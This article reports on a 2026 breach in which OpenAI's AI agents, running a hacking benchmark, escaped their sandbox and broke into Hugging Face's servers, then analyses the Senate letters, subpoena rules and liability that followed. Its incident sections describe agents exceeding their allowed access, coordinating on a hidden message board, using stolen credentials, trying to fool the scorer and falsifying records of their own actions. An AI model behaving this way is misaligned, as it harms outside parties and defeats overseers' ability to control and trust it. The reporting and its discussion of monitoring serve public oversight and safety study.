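# The September 2026 Senate letters to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach

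## The breach and what was publicly known by 9 September 2026

On 9 and 10 September 2026, three United States senators wrote separately to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a breach in July. AI systems that OpenAI was testing had got out of their test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation in the name of a Senate subcommittee, while Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, both Democrats, sent their own letters. By then, much about the breach was public, and most of that information came from OpenAI.

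### What OpenAI was testing

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Some of those datasets contain material from benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, which is why OpenAI's systems searched there.

OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, the model is shown a weakness in a piece of software and must produce a working attack that uses it. To prove the attack worked, the model submits a "flag", a string of data that it should be able to read only after the attack succeeds. The models took the test as agents, which are AI models that use software tools to complete a task step by step, running a command, reading the result and then picking the next command. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, and OpenAI meant each one to work alone.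 Such a model also writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) likens it to thinking aloud. The chain of thought later became the main evidence for why the agents acted as they did.

OpenAI's products use classifiers, which are filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous hacking. In its technical report on the breach, published on 26 August 2026 (the August report), OpenAI explains that it switched them off for ExploitGym to measure the upper limit of what its models could do, so that it could choose safeguards before a release. With the filters on, a low score could have meant either a weak model or an effective filter. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's coding product gives a model, and without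 the second model that can review risky actions there.

The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Its one opening was Artifactory, an in-house package server that could reach the internet. OpenAI let agents use the server to install software, and it became their main way out. It is hard to say exactly how much the missing protections mattered, but in preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and tools could cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99 per cent.

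### From the first note to the break-in

The behaviour began in training, two months before the breach. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note on the package server asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and started adding their own. OpenAI counts the 12 May note as the first entry on what became a message board. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. The same day, more than six weeks before the breach, agents doing unrelated research found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the web and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that ties this episode to the July breach.

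OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents on the internet without permission. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agent traffic then grew until the server failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found signs of the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. They closed the known route to administrator rights, and rebuilding the server wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not grasp that the board existed or what it meant that agents were talking to each other.

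Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, according to the August report. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* gives the date as 8 July. Hawley later called the decision to resume testing reckless. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Over the next three days agents used these, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's software, to get from ordinary user accounts to the company's production servers. They gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after they could first run commands on a single server. By the end they had run their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials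 for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. The alert that led to the answer went off at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned agents inside OpenAI's own network. At 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI identified its agents as the source a week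 after the intrusion ended, and part of the proof came from Hugging Face's records.

### What the two companies disclosed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, though the company did not know which model the agents used. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it had reported the incident to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as apparently one of the first in which an AI agent had driven a cyberattack. Nobody outside the two companies yet had reason to suspect that the attack came from a test at an American laboratory.

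On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the breach to its own models, which it said had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, the company updated the post to say that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, two of which they had only read. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline at about the same time. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's summary that investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that the only customer content the intruder had reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Hugging Face's start date is earlier than the one in the August report because it also counted the agents' preparations on a hijacked outside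 machine.

Through July both companies mostly wrote of "the agent" or "the models", so a reader could easily picture a single runaway program. That changed on 5 August, when OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference about the message board and how it began in May. On 26 August OpenAI published the August report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had also invited in staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and their outside examination came out the same day.

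According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the August report's central admission was that alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds to finish a task. Rewarding this makes a model more likely to do it again, and the rate of such probing rose over one of the training runs behind the main model. The test then made the behaviour worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of these may have no solution. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to reach the board.

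OpenAI already had software that checks chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company now estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. I would treat that estimate with some caution, since OpenAI had by then used the breach itself to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

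In its August report, OpenAI concedes that the early warnings it missed "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary has "should" instead of "could". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those warnings, and they became the core of the political case against the company.

### What the outside investigators found

Most later coverage repeated numbers from the METR and Redwood review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part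 in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own test results. In many chains of thought, the agents explicitly acknowledged that the activity was out of scope. OpenAI's summary quotes one agent that reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal almost at once. A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the hacking was unethical.

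The review also changed the accepted account of the motive. In July both companies had said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the flag for any task. They held back because they assumed, from the published ExploitGym paper, that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues to how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small falsified passages. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so none of this could have raised their scores.

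OpenAI's summary supports this reading, although the August report still describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. The review has better evidence on this point because the reviewers had the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had inferred the motive from the intruder's commands. But the reviewers relied on AI to read most of that reasoning, one of several limits that Blumenthal later raised in his letter.

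### Which models acted

The disclosures could have confused readers about the models. On 21 July OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that the second model would later be released to customers. On 28 July the company wrote that this model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. On 10 August House Democrats (2026) asked Altman whether the public accounts described two models or two versions of one.

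Two models carried out the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that goes by different names in later documents. OpenAI's summary calls the internal model Internal Model 1 (IM1), while the METR and Redwood review calls it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". IM1 accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent. OpenAI had trained IM1 for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and both traits are easy to see in what it did.

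The August description of IM1 as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with the July phrase "even more capable". Scale refers to a model's size, and models of similar size can differ in ability depending on their training. The Next Web reported that the two were comparable in capability rather than scale.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents repeated the attack on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) dates the model's general release to 9 July, while the test was under way. Customers got it with the safeguards that the test version lacked. On 28 July, OpenAI stated that no model "planned for upcoming release" had helped to exploit Hugging Face. The statement was accurate, but it did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

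It also left out a third model. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model used key material from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI writes that this model had no part in the Hugging Face breach and was not meant for release, but came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. Astra went on sale on 3 September, six days before the first of the senators' letters.

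### What was still missing

Some of the most useful facts were still not public on 9 September. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The reviewers, who had seen it, reported that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, which makes it hard to argue that the agents had simply misread the task. OpenAI had not named the people who let the June run continue or approved the July restart, and it had not explained how far up the company the late May observation was reported. The list of affected services was also unsettled. That same week, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites that the company had not disclosed.

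## Who wrote, and how a senator's letter differs from a subcommittee investigation

The senators asked about several of those gaps in their letters. OpenAI did not have to reply to any of the three. If it refused, however, the subcommittee Hawley chairs could issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. Blumenthal and Van Hollen wrote without that power.

| | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Chris Van Hollen |
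|---|---|---|---|
| Party and state | Republican, Missouri | Democrat, Connecticut | Democrat, Maryland |
| Date of letter | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Capacity | Subcommittee chair, opening an investigation | Individual senator | Individual senator |
| Deadline | 1 October | 24 September | 17 September (reported) |
| Questions | 16, plus a request for documents | 7, some in several parts | No count reported |
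| Main demand | Internal records of the breach and of how OpenAI's leaders handled it | A full list of incidents, and an account of any limits on the outside review | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information for assessing OpenAI's models |

Blumenthal's column in the table is the most reliable, because the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) published his whole letter. The number of questions and the deadline in Hawley's letter come from Axios' *Scoop*, the first news report of it. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley also wanted detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions. Van Hollen's main demand comes from ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story. His deadline is the least reliable entry, because it comes from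 TMTPost, a Chinese business news site that was summarising other reports.

The deadlines fell on three successive Thursdays. Van Hollen allowed a week but had no means of enforcing his deadline. Blumenthal allowed 15 days and Hawley 22.

In that week's coverage, Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen are the only senators reported to have sent letters. The Associated Press story leaves out Blumenthal and TechSpot's leaves out Van Hollen, so a reader of just one could easily have miscounted the letters. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, also worked on AI that week, announcing a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and organising a briefing for senators on 16 September.

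### Dates and senders

News outlets give three different days for Hawley's letter. Kapko says he wrote it on Tuesday, Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* dates it to Wednesday, and the Associated Press says he launched the investigation on Thursday. Wednesday is right for the letter. The copy attached to Kapko's article has 9 September, a Wednesday, in its title, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* gives the same date. Tuesday looks like a mistake, because the letter mentions public warnings that three Anthropic researchers had made "just this week", and the resignation post that set off the discussion appeared only on Tuesday. Thursday is when Axios broke the story and most people heard of the investigation.

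Blumenthal's letter became public first. MLex's *US Senator Blumenthal questions OpenAI about Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported it at 19:00 GMT on Wednesday, mid-afternoon in Washington. Targeted News Service's copy of Van Hollen's press release is dated Thursday.

Law360 describes the senders as members of one Homeland Security subcommittee. For the two Wednesday letters, this matches the membership list in The Census Project's *Revisions to Census Oversight Committees in the 119th Congress* (2025). In February 2025 the subcommittee had seven members: Hawley as chair, three other Republicans, and the Democrats Andy Kim, Elissa Slotkin and Blumenthal. But readers could wrongly infer that both men wrote on the subcommittee's behalf. Blumenthal signed as a United States senator and mentioned no committee. Van Hollen was not a member of the subcommittee or its parent, the Committee on Homeland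 Security and Governmental Affairs.

### What a subpoena would take

A request letter is a letter from a single member of Congress asking for information. Any senator can send one on any subject, and the recipient is free to ignore it. The power to compel an answer belongs to the Senate and its committees. Paragraph 1 of Senate Rule XXVI authorises each standing committee, "including any subcommittee", to require witnesses and documents "by subpoena or otherwise", but it gives individual senators no such power.

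Committees then write their own rules on who may use this power. Most Senate committees delegate it to the chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. Hawley's subcommittee is stricter. Its *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management* (2025) require Hawley to first notify the ranking minority member, the senior member from the other party, who was Kim on the 2025 list. Hawley can go ahead if Kim approves or does not object within two working days. If Kim objects, Hawley needs a subcommittee vote.

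He must then notify the chair and ranking member of the full committee, Rand Paul and Gary Peters, and wait two more working days. Paul and Peters can waive the wait, but neither can veto the subpoena at this stage. Hawley can also shorten the wait by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent.

With four of the seven seats, Republicans could win a vote over Kim's objection. Getting to the vote might be harder, because the subcommittee can do business only with a third of its members present, including at least one from the minority. The full committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025) let a chair poll members on a subpoena without a meeting, but any member can insist on one. The three Democrats could therefore stall a subpoena if one demanded a meeting and all of them stayed away. Blumenthal seems unlikely to have joined them,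 since he had just written his own angry letter about the same breach.

Paul, as chair of the full committee, could avoid most of these steps. He can issue a subpoena without anyone's consent after giving Peters 72 hours' notice, not counting weekends. He can also order depositions, in which senators or their staff question a witness under oath, usually in private. Hawley's subpoena rule covers witnesses and documents at a hearing but does not provide for depositions.

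The letter of 9 September used none of these powers. Despite talk of a Senate investigation, it was a request from a senator who could later try to compel an answer. Alabama had already gone further by issuing a subpoena to the company, which the state's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), dated 24 August.

### When a false answer is a crime

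A company can commit a crime by lying to Congress in writing, even without an oath or a subpoena, depending on who is asking. The main law, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government. A statement is material if it could influence the government body's decision.

Section 1001 applies to Congress only in part. It covers administrative business, such as claims for payment, and documents that the law requires someone to submit. It also covers "any investigation or review" under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress", if it is consistent with the rules of the House or Senate.

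Hawley's inquiry appears to meet these conditions, so a deliberate lie in OpenAI's answers to his 16 questions could lead to prosecution. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty under section 1001 to lying in a written statement to the congressional intelligence committees about a planned Trump building in Moscow.

The same lie in a reply to Blumenthal or Van Hollen would probably not be a crime under this law. A prosecutor could argue that a senator's own office is an "office of the Congress", but the phrase comes at the end of a list of official bodies and more naturally means something like the Congressional Budget Office. Blumenthal might have strengthened his position by writing in his role as the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which has the same parent committee as Hawley's. But he would still have been acting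 without the subcommittee's Republican chair, so a court might not have accepted that the subcommittee had authorised the inquiry.

Section 1505 of the same title makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct an inquiry by either chamber of Congress or one of their committees. A separate definition extends this to false statements and to withholding, altering or destroying documents for an improper purpose. If someone at OpenAI had deleted messages to keep them from Hawley, that could have been an offence before any subpoena was issued.

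Section 1505 does not mention subcommittees, though a subcommittee acts under its parent committee's authority. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the section can cover an inquiry opened without a formal vote, which helps Hawley. In *United States v. Bowser* (2020), another appeals court refused to apply the section to an investigation by the Office of Congressional Ethics, because that office is neither a chamber of Congress nor a committee. By that reasoning, the section does not cover a lone senator's request either.

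Declining to answer a request is not in itself a crime under either section. OpenAI could have answered twelve of Hawley's questions truthfully and left four blank, as long as it did not omit those answers to deceive him.

### If OpenAI had ignored the letters

If OpenAI had let all three deadlines pass without responding, Van Hollen could have complained publicly or drafted a bill on 18 September. He had some influence over federal agencies through their budgets, but this gave him no power over OpenAI. The Census Project's *U.S. Senate Organizes Census Committees for the 119th Congress* (2025) lists him as the senior Democrat on the Appropriations subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department. The department's budget includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and TMTPost reported that this was one of the agencies he wanted OpenAI to give technical information to.

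Blumenthal's position a week later differed mainly because he sat on Hawley's subcommittee. He could have asked Hawley to include his seven questions in a subpoena, or asked an OpenAI witness those questions himself at a hearing. A witness who lied under oath there would also risk a perjury charge.

Hawley could have started on Friday 2 October by notifying Kim that he intended to issue a subpoena. If Kim had not objected by the end of Tuesday 6 October, Hawley could have notified Paul and Peters on Wednesday 7 October and issued the subpoena on Friday 9 October. With Kim's immediate approval and a certificate of urgency, he could have issued it on 2 October. If Kim had objected, Hawley would also have needed a meeting and a vote.

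OpenAI would have faced a penalty only if it then defied the subpoena, and even then not immediately. The Senate can refer a case to the Justice Department as contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, but prosecutors may decline to pursue it. The Senate can also authorise a civil lawsuit asking a federal court in Washington to order compliance, and defying that order would be contempt of court. Both processes normally need a vote of the whole Senate, so Hawley could not start either alone.

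Enforcing a Senate subpoena can take months. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, in October 2015 as part of an inquiry into sex trafficking. He refused to comply. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and in August, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to hand over the documents. On the same timetable, OpenAI could have resisted a subpoena until August 2027.

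That threat is weak when answers are needed quickly, as they were for the questions about a model already on sale. The power is still useful, because most companies would rather negotiate over documents than have the Senate vote on their conduct. Once a subcommittee has opened an investigation, their lawyers also have to check every sentence of a reply against section 1001.

### Why a disaster management subcommittee

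Hawley's panel is the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Until January 2025 it was the Subcommittee on Threats and Spending Oversight, a more obvious place for an inquiry into AI agents. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official list of subjects includes the census, the civil service, government information and Washington's city government, but does not list AI separately.

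Hawley's claim seems to rest on what a similar breach could do elsewhere. Kapko reports that Hawley asked in his letter what might happen if agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities. A power cut across several states would clearly be a disaster. The parent committee also oversees much of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the federal disaster agency and the agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattack.

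He can also cite a broader grant of authority in Senate Resolution 94, which funds the parent committee's work until 28 February 2027 and lets the committee "or any duly authorized subcommittee" conduct investigations. The first subject it lists, mismanagement and corruption in government, has little to do with OpenAI, but the Senate's funding resolutions for this committee have long also covered crime that affects national safety, such as computer fraud. A break-in that used other people's credentials fits that description fairly well.

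The question matters legally because section 1001 protects only investigations that follow the chamber's rules. In *Gojack v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction for contempt of Congress because a House committee had not properly authorised its subcommittee's inquiry. OpenAI's lawyers could have made a similar argument against Hawley, but it would probably have failed, because courts usually give committees broad discretion in deciding what they may investigate.

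Hawley had used a different panel, the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which he chaired, for an earlier inquiry into OpenAI. In September 2025, after a hearing of that subcommittee, he demanded records about chatbots and children from OpenAI and four other companies, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). A hacking inquiry would have fitted that subcommittee at least as well.

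### In what sense the letters were bipartisan

Senators of both parties questioned OpenAI about the same breach within two days, but they acted separately. Their letters shared no text or signatures, and the Associated Press was right to call them "separate queries". OpenAI could answer one senator and ignore another, and it had no duty to show Hawley what it told Blumenthal. In the House, a Republican chair and a Democratic ranking member had already signed a joint letter to OpenAI about the breach, dated 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

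Hawley and Blumenthal have worked together on AI before. In 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying a system. Blumenthal's press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), credits both senators with the bill. In the letter itself, Blumenthal calls it "my" act and mentions neither Hawley nor a subcommittee investigation.

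Kim was the Democrat whose support mattered most for a subpoena. If Hawley proposed one, Kim could approve it that day or object and force a vote. He had signed none of the three letters.

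## Hawley's investigation: recklessness and liability

Until Hawley proposed a subpoena, his investigation consisted of his letter and any reply OpenAI chose to send. In the letter, he called the company's conduct "reckless" and complained that it had "redacted many important details" from the August report. He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

### What Hawley wanted to know

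Hawley wrote that he was acting on "new, disturbing evidence", which Axios identifies as the findings of OpenAI's own investigation, so he was starting from facts the company had already admitted. Axios reports that his 16 questions concern the breach and OpenAI's response. Kapko reports that Hawley also wanted a lot of technical detail and wrote of "other incidents of AI models going rogue", which takes the inquiry beyond Hugging Face.

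Hawley requested documents including internal communications about the breach, technical records, and OpenAI's policies and procedures. According to The Next Web, he also requested records of how the company handles rogue AI activity in general.

The communications could reveal the most, because OpenAI says in its August report what its staff did on particular days but rarely who knew what, or why they decided as they did. The policies could show whether the on-call staff who let the June run continue broke a written rule to stop a test once an agent left its sandbox. There may have been no such rule. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it started adding a procedure for misaligned agents, with set triggers for raising the alarm and clearer rules on who can stop a run, only after the breach. The earlier lack of such a procedure partly excuses the on-call staff but looks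 worse for the company, which was running hacking tests with its filters off.

### Testing the charge of recklessness

News reports use the word "reckless" for two decisions. Axios applies it to OpenAI's failure to act more drastically once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, which best fits the advice of 27 June to let the run continue. Deccan Chronicle, carrying a Reuters story, applies it to continuing the tests, which also covers the restart on 7 July. The charge holds only if staff saw the behaviour and either understood it or had good reason to, and if the company restarted the tests without adequately fixing the problem.

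OpenAI concedes that staff saw the behaviour, but investigators reconstructed much of its timeline afterwards. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch material from the internet. By 4 June agents could use the server to send requests to any address they liked, and on 29 June they first ran their own code on it. OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed these events when they happened. Staff did notice three warnings, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who led the House letter of 10 August, counts the same three in a later letter published by his office. The Next Web counts two months between the first sign and detection. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's monitoring, but it is hard to call a company reckless about signs that nobody there had seen.

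The most disputed point is whether anyone understood the danger. OpenAI writes in its summary that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood", but does not say by whom. But on 27 June, more than a week before the restart, responders had recognised the message board and the route into the rest of the network, two of the main features of the July breach.

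The responders may still have missed what the alert meant. It was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections, and they could easily have expected a hacking test to set off that kind of alarm. OpenAI also calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the responders had no precedent to learn from. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident had a different excuse, which was that they did not know about the board. Together, these statements describe a company in which some people had the important facts but did not get them to those making the decisions. OpenAI more or less accepts this in its summary, which lists weak escalation among the causes of the breach.

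The repair closed the route to administrator rights but did not fully secure the server. Responders also removed the agents' shared password from new tests, restricted the kinds of request agents could send to the server, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The repair seemed to work at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. About 35 hours later, agents got through using what OpenAI calls a separate and previously unknown vulnerability. They rebuilt the message board by writing messages into the names of folders, which they could create without a password.

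OpenAI can therefore say that it fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents found new ones. But agents that were good at hacking and had already broken into the server once could still reach it, and the server could still reach the internet. After 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all, cut the test machines off from Artifactory, and at first denied them any outside connection. It could have taken these stronger measures on 5 July, though that would have meant a delay. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale two days after the restart, and internal messages might show whether the launch influenced the decision.

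The June advice is harder to defend than the July restart, although the restart got more attention. Responders at least tried a repair in July, while in June they left the test running for another week.

OpenAI has not responded directly to the word "reckless". A spokesperson told Kapko that the breach was a warning for the whole industry, and that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. OpenAI comes closest to a defence in the August report, where it stresses hindsight, unknown vulnerabilities and what it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

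### Recklessness and negligence

In law, negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The person need not have noticed the risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula that law schools still teach. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

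where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. To take invented figures, suppose that a week's delay to the tests would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and that a reasonable engineer would have seen a 10 per cent chance of a break-in costing outsiders $50 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so it would have been negligent not to wait.

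Recklessness also depends on the person's state of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have used for their criminal laws, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, is a little broader. It covers someone who knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious, and who fails to take a precaution whose burden is so small compared with the risk that the failure shows indifference.

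A negligent company normally has to compensate its victims for their losses, while a reckless one may also owe punitive damages, which are meant as punishment. In California, where OpenAI is based, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages over an employee's "conscious disregard" of others' rights or safety must usually also show that an officer, director or managing agent of the company was personally at fault. OpenAI's statement that its incident leaders did not know about the message board could therefore help it avoid a large punitive award.

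A plaintiff might reply that the company as a whole knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Under that approach, OpenAI knew in early July that its agents had a message board, had reached the internet, and had taken over an internal server. Other courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court refused to let the government combine different employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a company knowingly made false claims.

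Any one group at OpenAI may not have been able to see the risk to outsiders. The late May team had seen agents on the internet, and the July responders had seen a serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Someone who knew about both would have had good reason to worry about other companies, but OpenAI has not identified anyone who knew about both.

On the published facts, negligence is much easier to argue than recklessness. OpenAI's admission that it should have responded sooner is close to the language of negligence, although the company adds "with the benefit of hindsight" and a court would judge it on what was knowable then. Lawyers could not easily rely on the stronger measures of late July, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. The House Democrats wrote only of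 "potential negligence" in their August letter, which predates OpenAI's admissions about the early warnings. Hawley would need the internal messages to support the stronger word, recklessness.

### The details OpenAI left out

Kapko's paraphrase, that Hawley accused OpenAI of withholding important details, fits the August report better than "redacting", which usually means blacking out parts of a document. OpenAI mostly left information out or replaced names. In the report, it refers to one affected platform only as "Organization 1" and does not name the internal models. One chart, which shows agents probing their surroundings more and more often, covers "some part of training", which the caption does not specify. OpenAI published short extracts from the agents' chains of thought, but Casar complained in his follow-up letter that it had not released the logs he had asked for.

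By contrast, OpenAI gave a lot of technical detail, including the minute at which agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server and how each of the main exploits worked. The serious gaps for Hawley's investigation are that OpenAI does not name the staff who made the June and July decisions or identify anyone who heard about the late May observation.

OpenAI doesn't explain the name "Organization 1" when introducing it, though sparing another company embarrassment or further attacks would be an ordinary reason. It partly explains the gaps about people by writing that the report "focuses on the technical lessons" and that it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. That is a reasonable scope for one report, but it left the public with a full account of the agents' actions and little detail about those of the managers, who are the subject of the recklessness charge.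 Hawley also complained that the outside reviewers "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it.

Some of the missing material may be hard to get. OpenAI says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way so they can claim legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential. Courts do not always accept the claim. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Congress maintains that it does not have to honour this privilege, though committees often do. Hawley would have a stronger claim to ordinary staff messages from May, June and July, most of which predate any lawyer's involvement.

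### Who is liable when an agent breaks in

The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so a court cannot fine it or order it to pay. It also does not count as an "agent" in the legal sense, like an employee whose wrongs the employer must answer for. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The "who" in Hawley's question is therefore fairly easy to answer for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI both built the models and was running them. It would be harder if a customer had set the agents to work, because the developer and the customer could each blame the other. In OpenAI's case, it is difficult to find a law that covers what happened.

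Negligence is the most natural claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, and that breaking that duty caused its loss. The May and June warnings would help show that OpenAI broke its duty. OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face's own vulnerabilities, and users who had left their credentials on the open web, were partly to blame, which in most states would reduce the damages. A bigger obstacle is that courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial harm, with no injury to a person or to property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's highest court ruled that businesses could not recover income they had lost because of a huge gas leak nearby. Hugging Face's main costs were probably staff time, investigators and rebuilt systems, so its lawyers would have to argue that the intrusion counted as damage to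 property.

Hawley prefers to think of agents as products. At a hearing of his subcommittee on 30 September, he said that if a company makes such a product recklessly and it causes significant harm, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Traditional product liability is stricter in one way, because a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product can be liable for the harm even if it took every reasonable care.

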